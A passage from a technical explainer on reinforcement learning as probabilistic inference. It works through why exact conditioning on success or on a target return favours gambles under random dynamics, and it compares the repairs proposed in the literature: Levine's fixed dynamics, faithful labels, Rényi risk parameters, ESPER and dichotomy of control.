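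Something other than a better estimate of the model's own later moves could also explain the better play. Winning moves are rarer in a list of all possible games than in random play, for both players. With five squares empty, for example, a winning move completes one game, while a move that lets play continue can lead to as many as 24. This may be why the unconditioned model scored 0.573 moving first, when a player choosing squares at random would score about 0.65.

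It also means the model first learned from opponents who seldom took a winning square, then faced one who took it more often. Fine-tuning corrected the model's predictions of both its opponent's moves and its own, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The second-player scores are also hard to explain by the theorem alone, since the model always moved first in the fine-tuning games. It presumably learned something about the board that was useful from either side.

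### Larger models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured predictor-policy incoherence in a full-scale language model. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* reports results only for small problems that can be solved exactly, and leaves sequence models to future work. It suggests training one on a controlled set of recorded games, of chess for example, so that researchers can compute the answers to both questions and compare them with the model's choices.

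Several papers have trained or tested larger models on tic-tac-toe, but for other purposes. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used it to study whether reinforcement learning improves decisions, partly because leading models had barely beaten a random opponent in a 2024 study. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on the game to examine what they learn internally.

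The leading models have since improved. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that they now play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Among smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash made about 0.5 mistakes per 100 moves, and the others made between 4 and 12. Longer games remain harder. In Connect Four, perfect play by both sides takes at least 20 moves each, but the leading models lost after an average of 10.3 moves.

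Scores like these cannot show whether a model is incoherent. A model may open badly because it underestimates its own later play, or because it doesn't know which opening is good. It may also be right to avoid a demanding line. If a model made 12 mistakes in 100 moves in the ten-card game, starting with a diamond would win about 32 per cent of the time, and starting with a heart would be the better choice. At 4 mistakes in 100, the diamond would win about 69 per cent of the time, and a model that still preferred the heart would be underestimating its own later play.

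## Additive rewards and the exact posterior that prefers a gamble

Every example so far has ended in success or failure. In many tasks, the agent instead receives a positive or negative reward at each step and tries to maximize the total. Researchers can still condition on success if they turn each reward into the probability of a yes-or-no event. The standard conversion works well when the dynamics are deterministic, but when outcomes depend on chance, it can favour a gamble that is much worse on average.

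A driver, for example, parks in the same street every day. She can pay one euro at the meter or leave without paying. On half the days, a warden comes and charges a 10-euro fine to anyone who hasn't paid. If we count costs as negative rewards, paying returns −1 every day. Not paying returns 0 or −10 with equal probability, which averages −5. So far she has tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to pay, for an average return of −3.

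### Optimality variables

In his tutorial, Levine attaches an *optimality variable* to each step of an episode. It is either true or false, and it is true with probability

P(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A reward of 0 makes the variable certain to be true, a reward of −1 makes it true with probability 0.37, and a reward of −10 with probability 0.00005. The success event is that all the variables are true. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* that "optimal" is a loose name for this event, since it means only that a higher reward makes the event more probable.

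The exponential is convenient because multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents. The probability that every variable is true along a trajectory is therefore exp(return), and Bayes' rule gives

P(trajectory | all optimal) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(return)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With deterministic dynamics and equal priors, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest return. Russo contrasts this "exponential tilting" with conditioning on a hard success event, such as a correct answer. Tilting removes no trajectory but makes those with low returns rarer.

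A positive reward would give a "probability" above 1, so Levine subtracts the highest possible reward from every reward. If all episodes have the same number of steps, this multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the total.

### The average of exponentials

A *backup* is a rule for working out the value of an action from the values of the states that can follow it. The success weight q(s, a) is now exp(r(s, a)) times the average of v(s′) over the possible next states. Let Q and V be the logarithms of q and v. Then

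Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where E stands for the average over next states under the true dynamics. An agent that wants the highest expected return uses a simpler backup:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

If only one next state is possible, the two backups agree, because the logarithm undoes the exponential. If several are possible and their values differ, the first backup always gives the higher result, because the exponential gives good outcomes more weight. Levine warns that a single very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when much worse outcomes are likely.

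Skipping the meter costs the driver nothing at first and leads to a state worth 0 or −10. The first backup gives skipping a value of log(0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10)), or −0.69, while the ordinary one gives −5. Paying is worth −1 under both. Exact conditioning therefore ranks the gamble above paying. With equal priors, the success weights are 0.50 for not paying and 0.37 for paying, so the driver skips the meter with probability 0.50 / 0.87, or 0.58. Given that she didn't pay and that all the variables are true, the probability that no warden came is 0.99995.

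The exponential causes no such trouble when each action has a fixed reward, because a higher reward always has a higher exponential and the order of the actions stays the same. If not paying always cost 5 euros, its weight would be exp(−5), or 0.007, and the driver would skip the meter less than 2 per cent of the time. When an action's reward is random, we average the exponentials of its possible rewards, and the exponentials of very bad outcomes are all close to zero. The 10-euro fine already adds almost nothing to that average. Raising it to 1,000 euros would leave the probability of not paying at 0.58, although not paying would now cost 500 euros a day on average.

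Levine's backup takes the same kind of average over the agent's own later actions. Giving the best action extra weight makes sense there because the agent can choose it, but the driver cannot choose whether the warden comes.

Conditioning lowers her average return from −3 to −3.30. Each further round multiplies the odds of not paying by 1.36, so repeating it moves her towards never paying and an average of −5. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem that conditioning cannot lower the success rate. Success here means that all the optimality variables are true, and the probability of that rises from 0.434 to 0.444. But when chance is involved, a higher probability of success need not mean a higher average return.

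### The price of optimism

In the photographer's case, conditioning amounted to assuming some control over the road, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. That penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed probabilities from the true ones, and it can be small, as in the driver's case. Being certain that no warden will come, when the true chance is one half, incurs a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. This is less than the meter fee of 1, so assuming good luck scores better than paying.

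If the warden stays away with probability p, assuming that she certainly will carries a penalty of −log p. Exact conditioning then favours the gamble whenever p is above about 0.37, but the gamble has the higher average return only when p is above 0.9.

### Lowering the temperature

The balance between the fee and the penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Researchers often divide each reward by a *temperature* α before taking the exponential, so that the probability of a true optimality variable becomes exp(r / α). A low temperature exaggerates differences in reward and a high one flattens them:

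| Temperature | Probability of not paying | Belief that no warden comes, if she doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.58 | over 0.999 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

At very high temperatures all returns have nearly the same weight, so the driver skips the meter about half the time. Lowering the temperature improves her choices at first, because the weights still depend mostly on the average returns. Lowering it below about 5 makes her choices worse, and below 1.44 she skips the meter more than half the time. At 1.44 the penalty for assuming good luck, α × log 2, has fallen to about the size of the fee.

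No temperature works well, because the temperature controls both how consistently she takes the option that looks better and how much she discounts bad luck. Making her choices more consistent also makes her keener to gamble, and at every temperature she skips the meter on at least 40 per cent of days.

With deterministic dynamics, lowering the temperature towards zero leads to the best policy. If not paying always cost 5 euros, the driver would skip the meter with probability 0.40 at a temperature of 10, 0.02 at a temperature of 1, and almost zero at 0.1. When the fine depends on chance, lowering the temperature towards zero leads to extreme gambling. At a temperature of 0.1, she would still be more likely to skip the meter than to pay even if the warden stayed away on only one day in 20,000.

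Even the unit matters. If she counted in cents instead of euros and left the temperature at 1, her rewards would be a hundred times larger, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.01.

Some algorithms adjust this scale as they learn. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) says that control as inference is inherently risk-seeking and that its own algorithm becomes more so as it improves. When the average cost falls, the algorithm multiplies the costs by a larger factor, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

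### Holding the dynamics fixed

As with the photographer's forecast, Levine's repair keeps the true dynamics and lets inference change only the policy. Exact conditioning gives a distribution over trajectories in which the driver skips the meter 58 per cent of the time and almost never meets a warden when she does. No policy of hers can produce that distribution, because a warden comes on half of the days whatever she does. The repair therefore uses the closest distribution that she can produce. This is *variational inference*, which approximates a distribution by the best member of a restricted family.

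"Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior. Levine shows that minimizing it is the same as maximizing

expected return + expected entropy of the policy

The *entropy* measures how random the agent's choices are. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and highest for one that picks every action equally often. The backup now takes an ordinary average of the next states' values, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).

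For the driver, the values are −1 for paying and −5 for not paying. The odds of paying are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so she pays with probability 0.98, and her average return is −1.07. It is now also safe to lower the temperature, because doing so only makes her choices more consistent. At a temperature of 0.1, she practically always pays.

This policy is no longer the answer to the original question of which action she probably took, given success. She could get the exact posterior by simulating many days, keeping each one with probability exp(return), and counting the actions among those she kept. For the repaired policy, she has to work out the average return of −5 before taking the exponential. Levine finds it somewhat unsatisfying that the repair departs from plain probabilistic inference.

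The entropy term also has a drawback. At a temperature of 1, the driver still skips the meter about once every eight weeks, although she gains nothing by it. Granados and colleagues, citing earlier work, mention that methods with fixed dynamics can produce policies that are too random. How random the policy is depends on the temperature, which the designer has to choose.

The choice between exact conditioning and fixed dynamics also matters in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring somebody's goals from their behaviour. An observer who assumes that the driver follows the exact posterior cannot explain by the fine alone why she nearly always pays. Not paying has a weight of at least 0.5 however large the fine is, because on half of the days it costs nothing. Paying has a weight of at most 1, even if the meter is free, so with equal priors the model gives paying a probability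 of at most two thirds. If she pays on 98 per cent of days, the observer would have to conclude that she finds paying itself rewarding.

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum causal entropy, a method that avoids this kind of mistake. They started from a different principle, but Levine shows that their algorithm is identical to his repair with fixed dynamics.

### Success in proportion to return

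The other repair keeps the conditioning but changes the success event. It uses Russo's labels, which make each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. On the driver's scale, −10 becomes 0, −1 becomes 0.9 and 0 becomes 1. When she pays, the day is therefore a success with probability 0.9. When she doesn't pay, the day is a success if no warden comes and a failure if one does, so half of these days are successes on average.

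Russo calls these labels *faithful* because the probability of success equals the average scaled return, for every policy. Averaging over chance before or after the scaling gives the same result, which is not true of the exponential. The guarantee that conditioning never lowers the success rate therefore becomes a guarantee about the average return. The driver pays with probability 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64, and her average return rises from −3 to −2.43:

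| Method | Probability of paying | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| coin toss | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| exact conditioning, temperature 1 | 0.42 | −3.30 |
| faithful labels, one round | 0.64 | −2.43 |
| fixed dynamics, temperature 1 | 0.98 | −1.07 |
| always paying | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The labels don't improve her forecast. Every successful day on which she didn't pay was a day without a warden, so her belief that no warden comes, given success, is exactly 1. This forecast is even more optimistic than the one under the exponential, but her choice has moved in the right direction.

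Faithful labels are slow because each round multiplies the odds of paying by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. She needs seven rounds to reach the 0.98 that fixed dynamics give at once, and she has no temperature to adjust to speed this up. She also has to know the best and worst possible returns before she can scale any return, and a wider range slows her down further, as it did for the options scored out of 20 instead of 10.

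In longer episodes, faithful labels also make the agent's choices depend on rewards it has already collected. Under exponential weighting, those rewards multiply the weights of all its options by the same factor and cancel. Suppose that, under faithful labels, a player's total can range from 0 to 100 points and her last move will add either 1 point or 2. If she has no points so far, the success weights are 0.01 and 0.02, and conditioning makes her twice as likely to choose the better move as the worse one. If she already has 50, the weights are 0.51 and 0.52, and she is almost indifferent. The better move ranks higher in both cases, but how strongly she favours it depends on points she can no longer change, so the state has to include her total so far.

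Levine raises another objection to a family of methods that weight recorded actions by their returns and then train a policy to imitate them. For example, a cyclist heading for a pothole can pass it safely on the left or the right, so the weighted record contains swerves in both directions and few rides straight ahead. If the program can represent only policies with a single peak, the policy that best fits this record peaks in the middle, and the cyclist rides into the hole. Levine's repair minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which would produce a policy that favors one side. A policy with two peaks could match the weighted record, so the error comes from the restriction to one peak rather than from the weights. The objection therefore applies to faithful labels only when the program cannot represent the conditioned policy.

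Replacing the exponential with another curve between 0 and 1 does not remove the problem, because only a straight-line relationship between return and probability ranks every gamble by its average return. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), which never exceeds 1 even for positive rewards. For the driver's returns, it gives paying a weight of 0.27 and not paying 0.25, so paying is slightly favored. But if the fee rose to 1.20 euros, the weight for paying would fall to 0.23 and not paying would be favored again, although it still costs 5 euros on average.

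### Choosing an attitude to risk

A *risk-seeking* agent accepts a lower expected return for a chance of a very good outcome, while a *risk-averse* agent accepts one to avoid bad outcomes. Work from 2024 and 2025 treats risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse behavior as settings of one parameter, with exact conditioning at the risk-seeking end.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, start from Levine's repair. They again look for the closest trajectory distribution that keeps the true dynamics, but they measure closeness with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A parameter η selects the member of the family. They prove that the agent then minimizes

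(1 / η) × log E[exp(η × C)]

where C is the total cost of the episode plus the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions taken. The logarithms play the part of the entropy term. As η approaches 0, the result becomes Levine's repair. As η approaches −1, it becomes the exact posterior policy. Ito and Kashima point out that nobody had previously known what objective the exact posterior policy optimizes when the dynamics are random.

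Applied to the driver, the parameter changes the certain cost that she treats as equivalent to the gamble of not paying:

| η | Equivalent certain cost of not paying | Probability of paying |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (exact posterior) | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| −0.1 | 3.80 | 0.94 |
| 0 (fixed dynamics) | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 8.63 | over 0.999 |

With a positive η, she acts as though the warden's visits were more frequent than they are. When η is −0.69, the equivalent cost equals the one-euro fee and she is indifferent. The temperature stays at 1 throughout, so η changes her attitude to risk without changing how random her choices are. Exact conditioning cannot separate the two.

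For small η, the equivalent cost is roughly the expected cost plus η / 2 times its variance, so a negative η rewards variability and a positive one penalizes it. The driver's gamble has an expected cost of 5 and a variance of 25. At an η of −0.1 the approximation gives 3.75, close to the true 3.80. At −1 it gives −7.5, even though the best she can do is pay nothing. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) likewise limits the approximation to small values of the parameter. Describing exact conditioning as "expected return plus a bonus for variance" therefore gives the right direction of the error but can greatly misstate its size.

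With deterministic dynamics, η makes no difference. The agent still picks its actions at random, so its cost varies from one episode to the next, but the logarithm in C cancels that variation exactly. C is therefore constant, and there is no risk to seek or avoid. For example, if not paying always cost 5 euros, the driver would pay with probability 0.982 and skip the meter with probability 0.018. Adding the logarithm of the probability to the cost gives 1 − 0.02 for paying and 5 − 4.02 for not paying, which is 0.98 in both cases.

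Ito and Kashima tested the parameter on the task of swinging up and balancing a simulated pendulum. They trained policies with several values of η on a pendulum of length 1, then lengthened it to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. The policies did about equally well on the original pendulum, but those with a higher η got worse by less when it was lengthened. The distribution of costs hardly changed at an η of 0.02, while at 0 the longest pendulum produced a second cluster of episodes with high costs. The evidence is limited to one simple task and one selected policy for each value of η. Training failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03 because the exponentials became numerically unstable, so the experiment didn't test values near −1, which gives the exact posterior. The usable range depends on the scale of the costs, so these values don't transfer to the driver.

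Granados and colleagues use a parameter β that works like a temperature and can also be negative. They illustrate it with a choice among three options. One pays 1 for certain, another pays 0 or 4 with equal odds, and the last pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The even gamble has the highest expected return, 2, while the other options average 1. The agent values each option at β × log E[exp(return / β)] and takes the best:

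| β | Certain 1 | 0 or 4 | 0 or 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (risk-averse) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | certain 1 |
| −10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0 or 4 |
| very large, either sign | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 or 4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0 or 4 |
| 1 (risk-seeking) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 0 or 10 |

To use this in larger problems, their program learns two models of the environment. It trains the first to match what really happens. The second can differ from the first at a penalty, and it becomes optimistic when β is positive and pessimistic when β is negative. The program then improves its policy inside the second model, with the penalty included in the rewards. This method deliberately uses the false control over chance that Levine's repair removes, and the designer chooses its degree and direction.

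In a test on a grid where random movements can push the agent over a cliff, the risk-seeking and risk-averse versions of the method took visibly different routes. The risk-seeking version earned an average return comparable to that of a standard risk-neutral algorithm, so moderate risk-seeking did little harm here, unlike in the driver's street.

A risk-seeking agent might explore more and so learn faster. Ito and Kashima mention this benefit, and *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* attributes an exploratory effect to the optimism in its own method. But optimism about chance is a poor substitute for deliberate exploration. A driver who has just moved to the street might sensibly skip the meter a few times to find out how often the warden comes. Exact conditioning would have her keep skipping it long after she knows, because it favours the gamble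 even when given the true probability of one half. She would lose an average of 2.30 euros a day compared with always paying.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, point out that control as inference fails to explore because it ignores the agent's uncertainty about its model of the world. They show that in some problems such an agent's total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Other researchers have obtained much better guarantees by adding a term for the agent's uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns.

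## Game-playing models told to reach a target score

Faithful labels turn a score into a success event before conditioning. Many programs instead condition on the score itself. In *return conditioning*, a developer trains a model on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the return the episode eventually reached. The developer then enters a high return, and the model acts as the recorded players did when they reached that return.

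The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It reads the states and actions so far and the return still to come. If the target is 50 points and the model has already collected 20, its next input is a target of 30. It is trained much like a language model, without estimating the value of each state. According to the original abstract, as Russo quotes it, the model "simply outputs the optimal actions".

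Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what such a model learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the target return, and P(g | s, a) is the probability that an episode ends with exactly that return after action a in state s, if the prior policy makes all later choices. This is the success-conditioned policy with "the return is g" as the success event, so how well it works depends on which return the developer asks for.

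### A gamble with a single decision

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions. The safe action always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. In the recorded games, the player chose each action a third of the time.

Suppose a developer asks for a return of 1. The safe action always produces it. One of the gambles, which averages −2.5, sometimes produces it, and the other never does. Of the episodes that returned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used that first gamble. The model copies these proportions, so its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17.

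The player used the gamble as often as the safe action, but the gamble produced half as many returns of 1, so it must return 1 half the time. To average −2.5, it must lose an average of 6 the rest of the time. The size of this loss doesn't affect the model's choices. If the gamble lost 600 instead of 6, it would still supply a third of the episodes that returned 1, so the model would still choose it one time in three.

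More data from the same player would not help, because one third is the true proportion. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game, it averaged −0.02 with the most favourable target. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.24, so the result is consistent with the calculation.

The trouble comes from the target. An action can return 1 with certainty or by luck, and a target of 1 does not limit the model to actions that are certain to return it. Luck that builds up over many steps and wrong estimates of later choices cannot be the cause, because the game has only one decision.

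Collecting new data from the model's own play helps. If the developer records every result and conditions on a return of 1 again, the odds of the safe action against the gamble double each time, as they did for the shopkeeper's ferry. After three rounds in all, the model gambles one time in nine and averages 0.61.

### How high to aim

In that game, the best action always reaches the target. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give an example in which a more ambitious target does real damage. One action always returns 10. Another returns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. Suppose that the recorded player chose each half the time:

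| Conditioning | Probability of the gamble | Chance of getting 100 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (recorded player) | 0.50 | 0.5% | 5.5 |
| return of 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| return of 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| faithful labels | 0.09 | 0.09% | 9.2 |

If a developer sets the target to the highest return in the record, the model always gambles. Conditioning makes it twice as likely as the recorded player to reach that target of 100, but lowers the average return from 5.5 to 1. Retraining on the model's own games cannot undo this, because those games contain only gambles.

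According to Yang and colleagues, Štrupl and colleagues (2022) found that retraining can also fail because repeated return conditioning diverges in some random environments. The convergence results for repeated success conditioning do not rule this out, because they assume that the success event stays the same in every round, while a return-conditioned model is trained on many targets at once.

Developers often count every episode with a return above some threshold as a success, instead of specifying an exact return. Russo studies this with a choice among 100 arms, whose returns lie between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine arms average 0.5, with most of their returns near 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9, and its returns are usually close to that. The prior policy pulls each arm equally often.

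The volatile arms in Russo's example differ slightly from one another. If we give all of them the distribution in the middle of his range, the results can be worked out exactly:

| Success event | Chance of success, special arm | Chance of success, volatile arm | Probability of the special arm | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (prior policy) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| faithful labels | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
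| return above 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| return above 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| return above 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| return above 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 gains more than twice as much as faithful labels, because the special arm's return nearly always exceeds 0.8 and the volatile arms' returns usually don't. But a volatile arm is more likely than the special one to return almost exactly 1, so thresholds above about 0.97 favour the volatile arms. At 0.99, the average return drops below that of the prior policy.

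Russo derives a formula for this trade-off. For a single decision,

gain with the threshold / gain with faithful labels = ratio of relative spreads × correlation

The relative spread is the square root of the action-influence. The correlation measures how well the two sets of success weights agree on which actions are better. At a threshold of 0.8, the relative spread is 2.6 times as large as with faithful labels and the correlation is 1, so the gain is 2.6 times as large. At 0.99, the spreads are nearly equal but the correlation is −1, so using the threshold loses about as much as using faithful labels would gain.

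Developers need the success weights to pick a threshold with the formula. Without them, they can test a few thresholds by running the resulting policies in the game. That requires access to the real environment, which developers who work only from records often lack.

### Conditions for a near-optimal result

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning performs nearly as well as the best policy if three conditions hold. Suppose an episode has H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

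- From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes reach the target return.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action in each state has one usual result, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward the agent collects, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

With a suitable target, the model's average return is then within

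ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

of the best possible. In a game of ten steps with one surprise in a thousand and a target that one episode in ten reaches, the gap is at most 1.3 points out of a possible 10. If only one episode in a hundred reaches the target, the formula gives 10.3, which guarantees nothing. A rarer target is more dangerous because luck may account for a larger share of the episodes that reached it. When ε is zero and the developer asks for exactly the best achievable return, the model is optimal, provided that some of the recorded episodes achieved it.

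In some random environments, no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two arms that return only 0 or 1. Suppose the good arm returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the poor arm with probability 0.1, and the recorded player pulled the good arm 10 times and the poor arm 90 times. Each arm then produced about 9 wins. A model told to score 1 therefore pulls each arm half the time and averages 0.5, although the good arm alone would average 0.9. A model told to score 0 does worse, because nearly all the losses came from the poor arm.

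If the good arm always paid and the poor one never did, every win would come from the good arm, however rarely the player had used it. A little randomness is enough to remove this advantage. If the good arm pays 99 per cent of the time, the poor arm pays 1 per cent of the time and the player uses the good arm on 1 per cent of pulls, the model again chooses each arm half the time.

Even in a deterministic environment, the data can contain too few successful episodes. In another of the paper's examples, the number of episodes needed to learn the right first move grows like 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps, so 20 steps require about ten billion episodes. This is because the recorded player seldom makes the good move, and a high return requires it many times. Methods based on *dynamic programming*, which work out the value of each state from the values of the states that can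 follow it, need only a record of each move on its own. They can combine the first half of one episode with the second half of another, while return conditioning generally needs the whole sequence to appear in a single episode.

A navigation experiment shows the same weakness. The training data were random walks on a plane with a goal in the middle, scored in several ways. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, most walks that reached it spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so few of them had a positive return. Return-conditioned models trained on these walks never learned to achieve a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because the differences between ordinary walks were then informative. The movements were deterministic, so luck in the environment did not affect the results.

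### Connect Four and 2048

According to Paster and colleagues, the usual tests didn't reveal the problem that chance causes. Atari games and simulated robots are almost deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. The researchers built two more games in which the same actions might not work again.

One game was Connect Four against an opponent that played perfectly, except that it failed to drop a piece in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time when it should have. The model moved first, so it could always force a win by playing well to the end. It could also try to stack four pieces in the rightmost column, which worked only if the opponent failed to block. Half of the training games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that used only the rightmost column. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

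To see the effect of luck, suppose that the careful player always won and the other won one game in five. Together they would win 120 out of 200 games, 20 of them in the rightmost column. A model that copied the winners and stuck to one plan would use the rightmost column in one game out of six and lose four in five of those games. Its average score would be 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−0.6), or 0.73.

The other game was a shortened version of 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. The player scored 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. A trained player and one that moved at random produced the five million steps in the records.

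The table gives the best average score of each method over three runs. CQL is a standard method that estimates the value of each action cautiously, and ESPER is the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose:

| Game | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives conflicting Connect Four scores for the return-conditioned transformer. Its main comparison lists 0.8, but the text says the transformer could not exceed 0.2, and a simpler network scored 0.24. If the lower figure is right, lucky wins in the rightmost column probably explain only part of the shortfall. The conclusion about ESPER holds with either figure, but CQL beats return conditioning if the lower one is right and loses to it otherwise.

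In the game 2048, using all five million steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve the return-conditioned model. A rough calculation from ESPER's results suggests why. They imply that the random player won about 30 per cent of its recorded games and the better player about 80 per cent. If each played half of the games, a win raises the probability that the better player was playing only from 1/2 to 8/11, because the random player also won fairly often. A model that imitated the two players in this proportion would win about 66 per cent of its games, and more records of the same players would not change that figure.

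### Conditioning on the average of similar episodes

ESPER changes the number that the model learns from. It works in three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the player's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network to predict what the environment will do next.
2. The program computes the average return of each cluster.
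3. A policy learns to predict actions from the current state and the cluster's average, instead of from the return that the episode happened to reach.

In the three-action game, the episodes can be clustered by action. A win and a loss from the same gamble then both get the label −2.5, and only the safe action gets the label 1. A model asked for 1 now always chooses the safe action.

The method follows from a theorem about *consistently achievable* targets, which the model reaches in every episode when asked. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a target is consistently achievable if and only if the posterior dynamics equal the true dynamics. This means that knowing that the target was reached does not change the probability of the next state, given the earlier states and actions. The photographer's success fails this test because knowing about it raises the probability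 of a clear road from 0.3 to 1.

Their measurements agree with the theorem. They trained several versions of ESPER on the three-action game with different settings, and the versions whose clusters revealed the outcome of the gamble played worse. In deterministic environments there are no chance outcomes to reveal, so each episode can form its own cluster and ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On nine sets of recordings from simulated robots, ESPER's scores were mostly close to those of the Decision Transformer.

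For the remedy to work, the second network must predict the environment reasonably well. Otherwise, its failures don't show which clusters contain luck. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to the settings, which the researchers tuned separately for each game. Finally, a single record can be clustered in many ways.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER can still be affected by luck in the rewards, because its second network predicts only the next state. If a slot machine pays out without changing anything else the model observes, ESPER may put wins and losses in separate clusters without penalty. They also point out that two clusters with the same average get the same label, even if the players in them behaved quite differently. The policy may then blend the two behaviours, like the program that steered the cyclist into the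 pothole between two safe routes.

They also found an error in the original theorem. Suppose a player goes left or right twice, and both first moves lead to the same place. One cluster contains the episodes with two equal moves, left-left and right-right, and the other contains left-right and right-left. Nothing in this game is random, so the clusters contain no information about chance. But a model given only its current position and the label "equal moves" goes left half the time at each step, so half of its episodes end up in the other cluster.

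Paster and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected the theorem, which now requires a policy that remembers the whole episode and so can repeat its first move. The error was harmless for many purposes. If each reward depends only on the current position and move, pairing the moves differently does not change the average total reward. Yang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for their method.

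That method, *dichotomy of control*, replaces the return with a learned code that summarizes what happens later in the episode. The code may contain information about the player's future actions, but not about the next reward or the next state beyond what the episode so far gives. To choose an action, the program draws many codes, estimates the average return of the episodes that go with each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, if training meets these restrictions exactly, the policy's true average return equals the estimate.

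Yang and colleagues contrast this with a proposal by Villaflor and colleagues from the same year, which also addresses the overoptimism of Decision Transformers by conditioning on a code for the future. They describe that method as limiting the total information in the code without separating actions from chance. A strict limit removes useful information about what the player will do, while a loose one lets the code include information about luck.

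Luck in the code is especially harmful if a program searches through possible futures and acts on the best one. Suppose it must choose between a certain 10 and a one per cent chance of 100. A planner that draws 100 futures for the gamble has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one worth 100, and if it finds one it will gamble, even if its model of the environment is perfectly accurate. It would avoid this mistake if it averaged the outcomes of the futures that start with the same action and then compared the averages.

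Yang and colleagues tested their method on the two-armed example in which return conditioning is indifferent between the arms. Trained on 1,000 pulls, it came close to the best possible score, even when the recorded player had used the better arm only 10 per cent of the time. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid where the player may slip sideways on the ice. From each version they recorded 100 episodes of a trained player who sometimes moved at random:

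| Share of random moves in the record | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% | dichotomy of control and the Decision Transformer did about equally well |
| 50% | dichotomy of control did better at every level of slipperiness |
| 70% | the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation of the record, while dichotomy of control still played reasonably well |

When the recorded player is good, imitating any successful episode is nearly enough, so luck matters little. Luck matters more when many of the successes came from poor play and good fortune. In simulated robots with added random movements, the new method's advantage was largest on harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid body. The method does not solve the problem of combining parts of different episodes.

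### Splitting a return into skill and luck

One can also calculate how much of a return was luck. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player called "nature". If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, they show that

return = average return at the start + skill + luck

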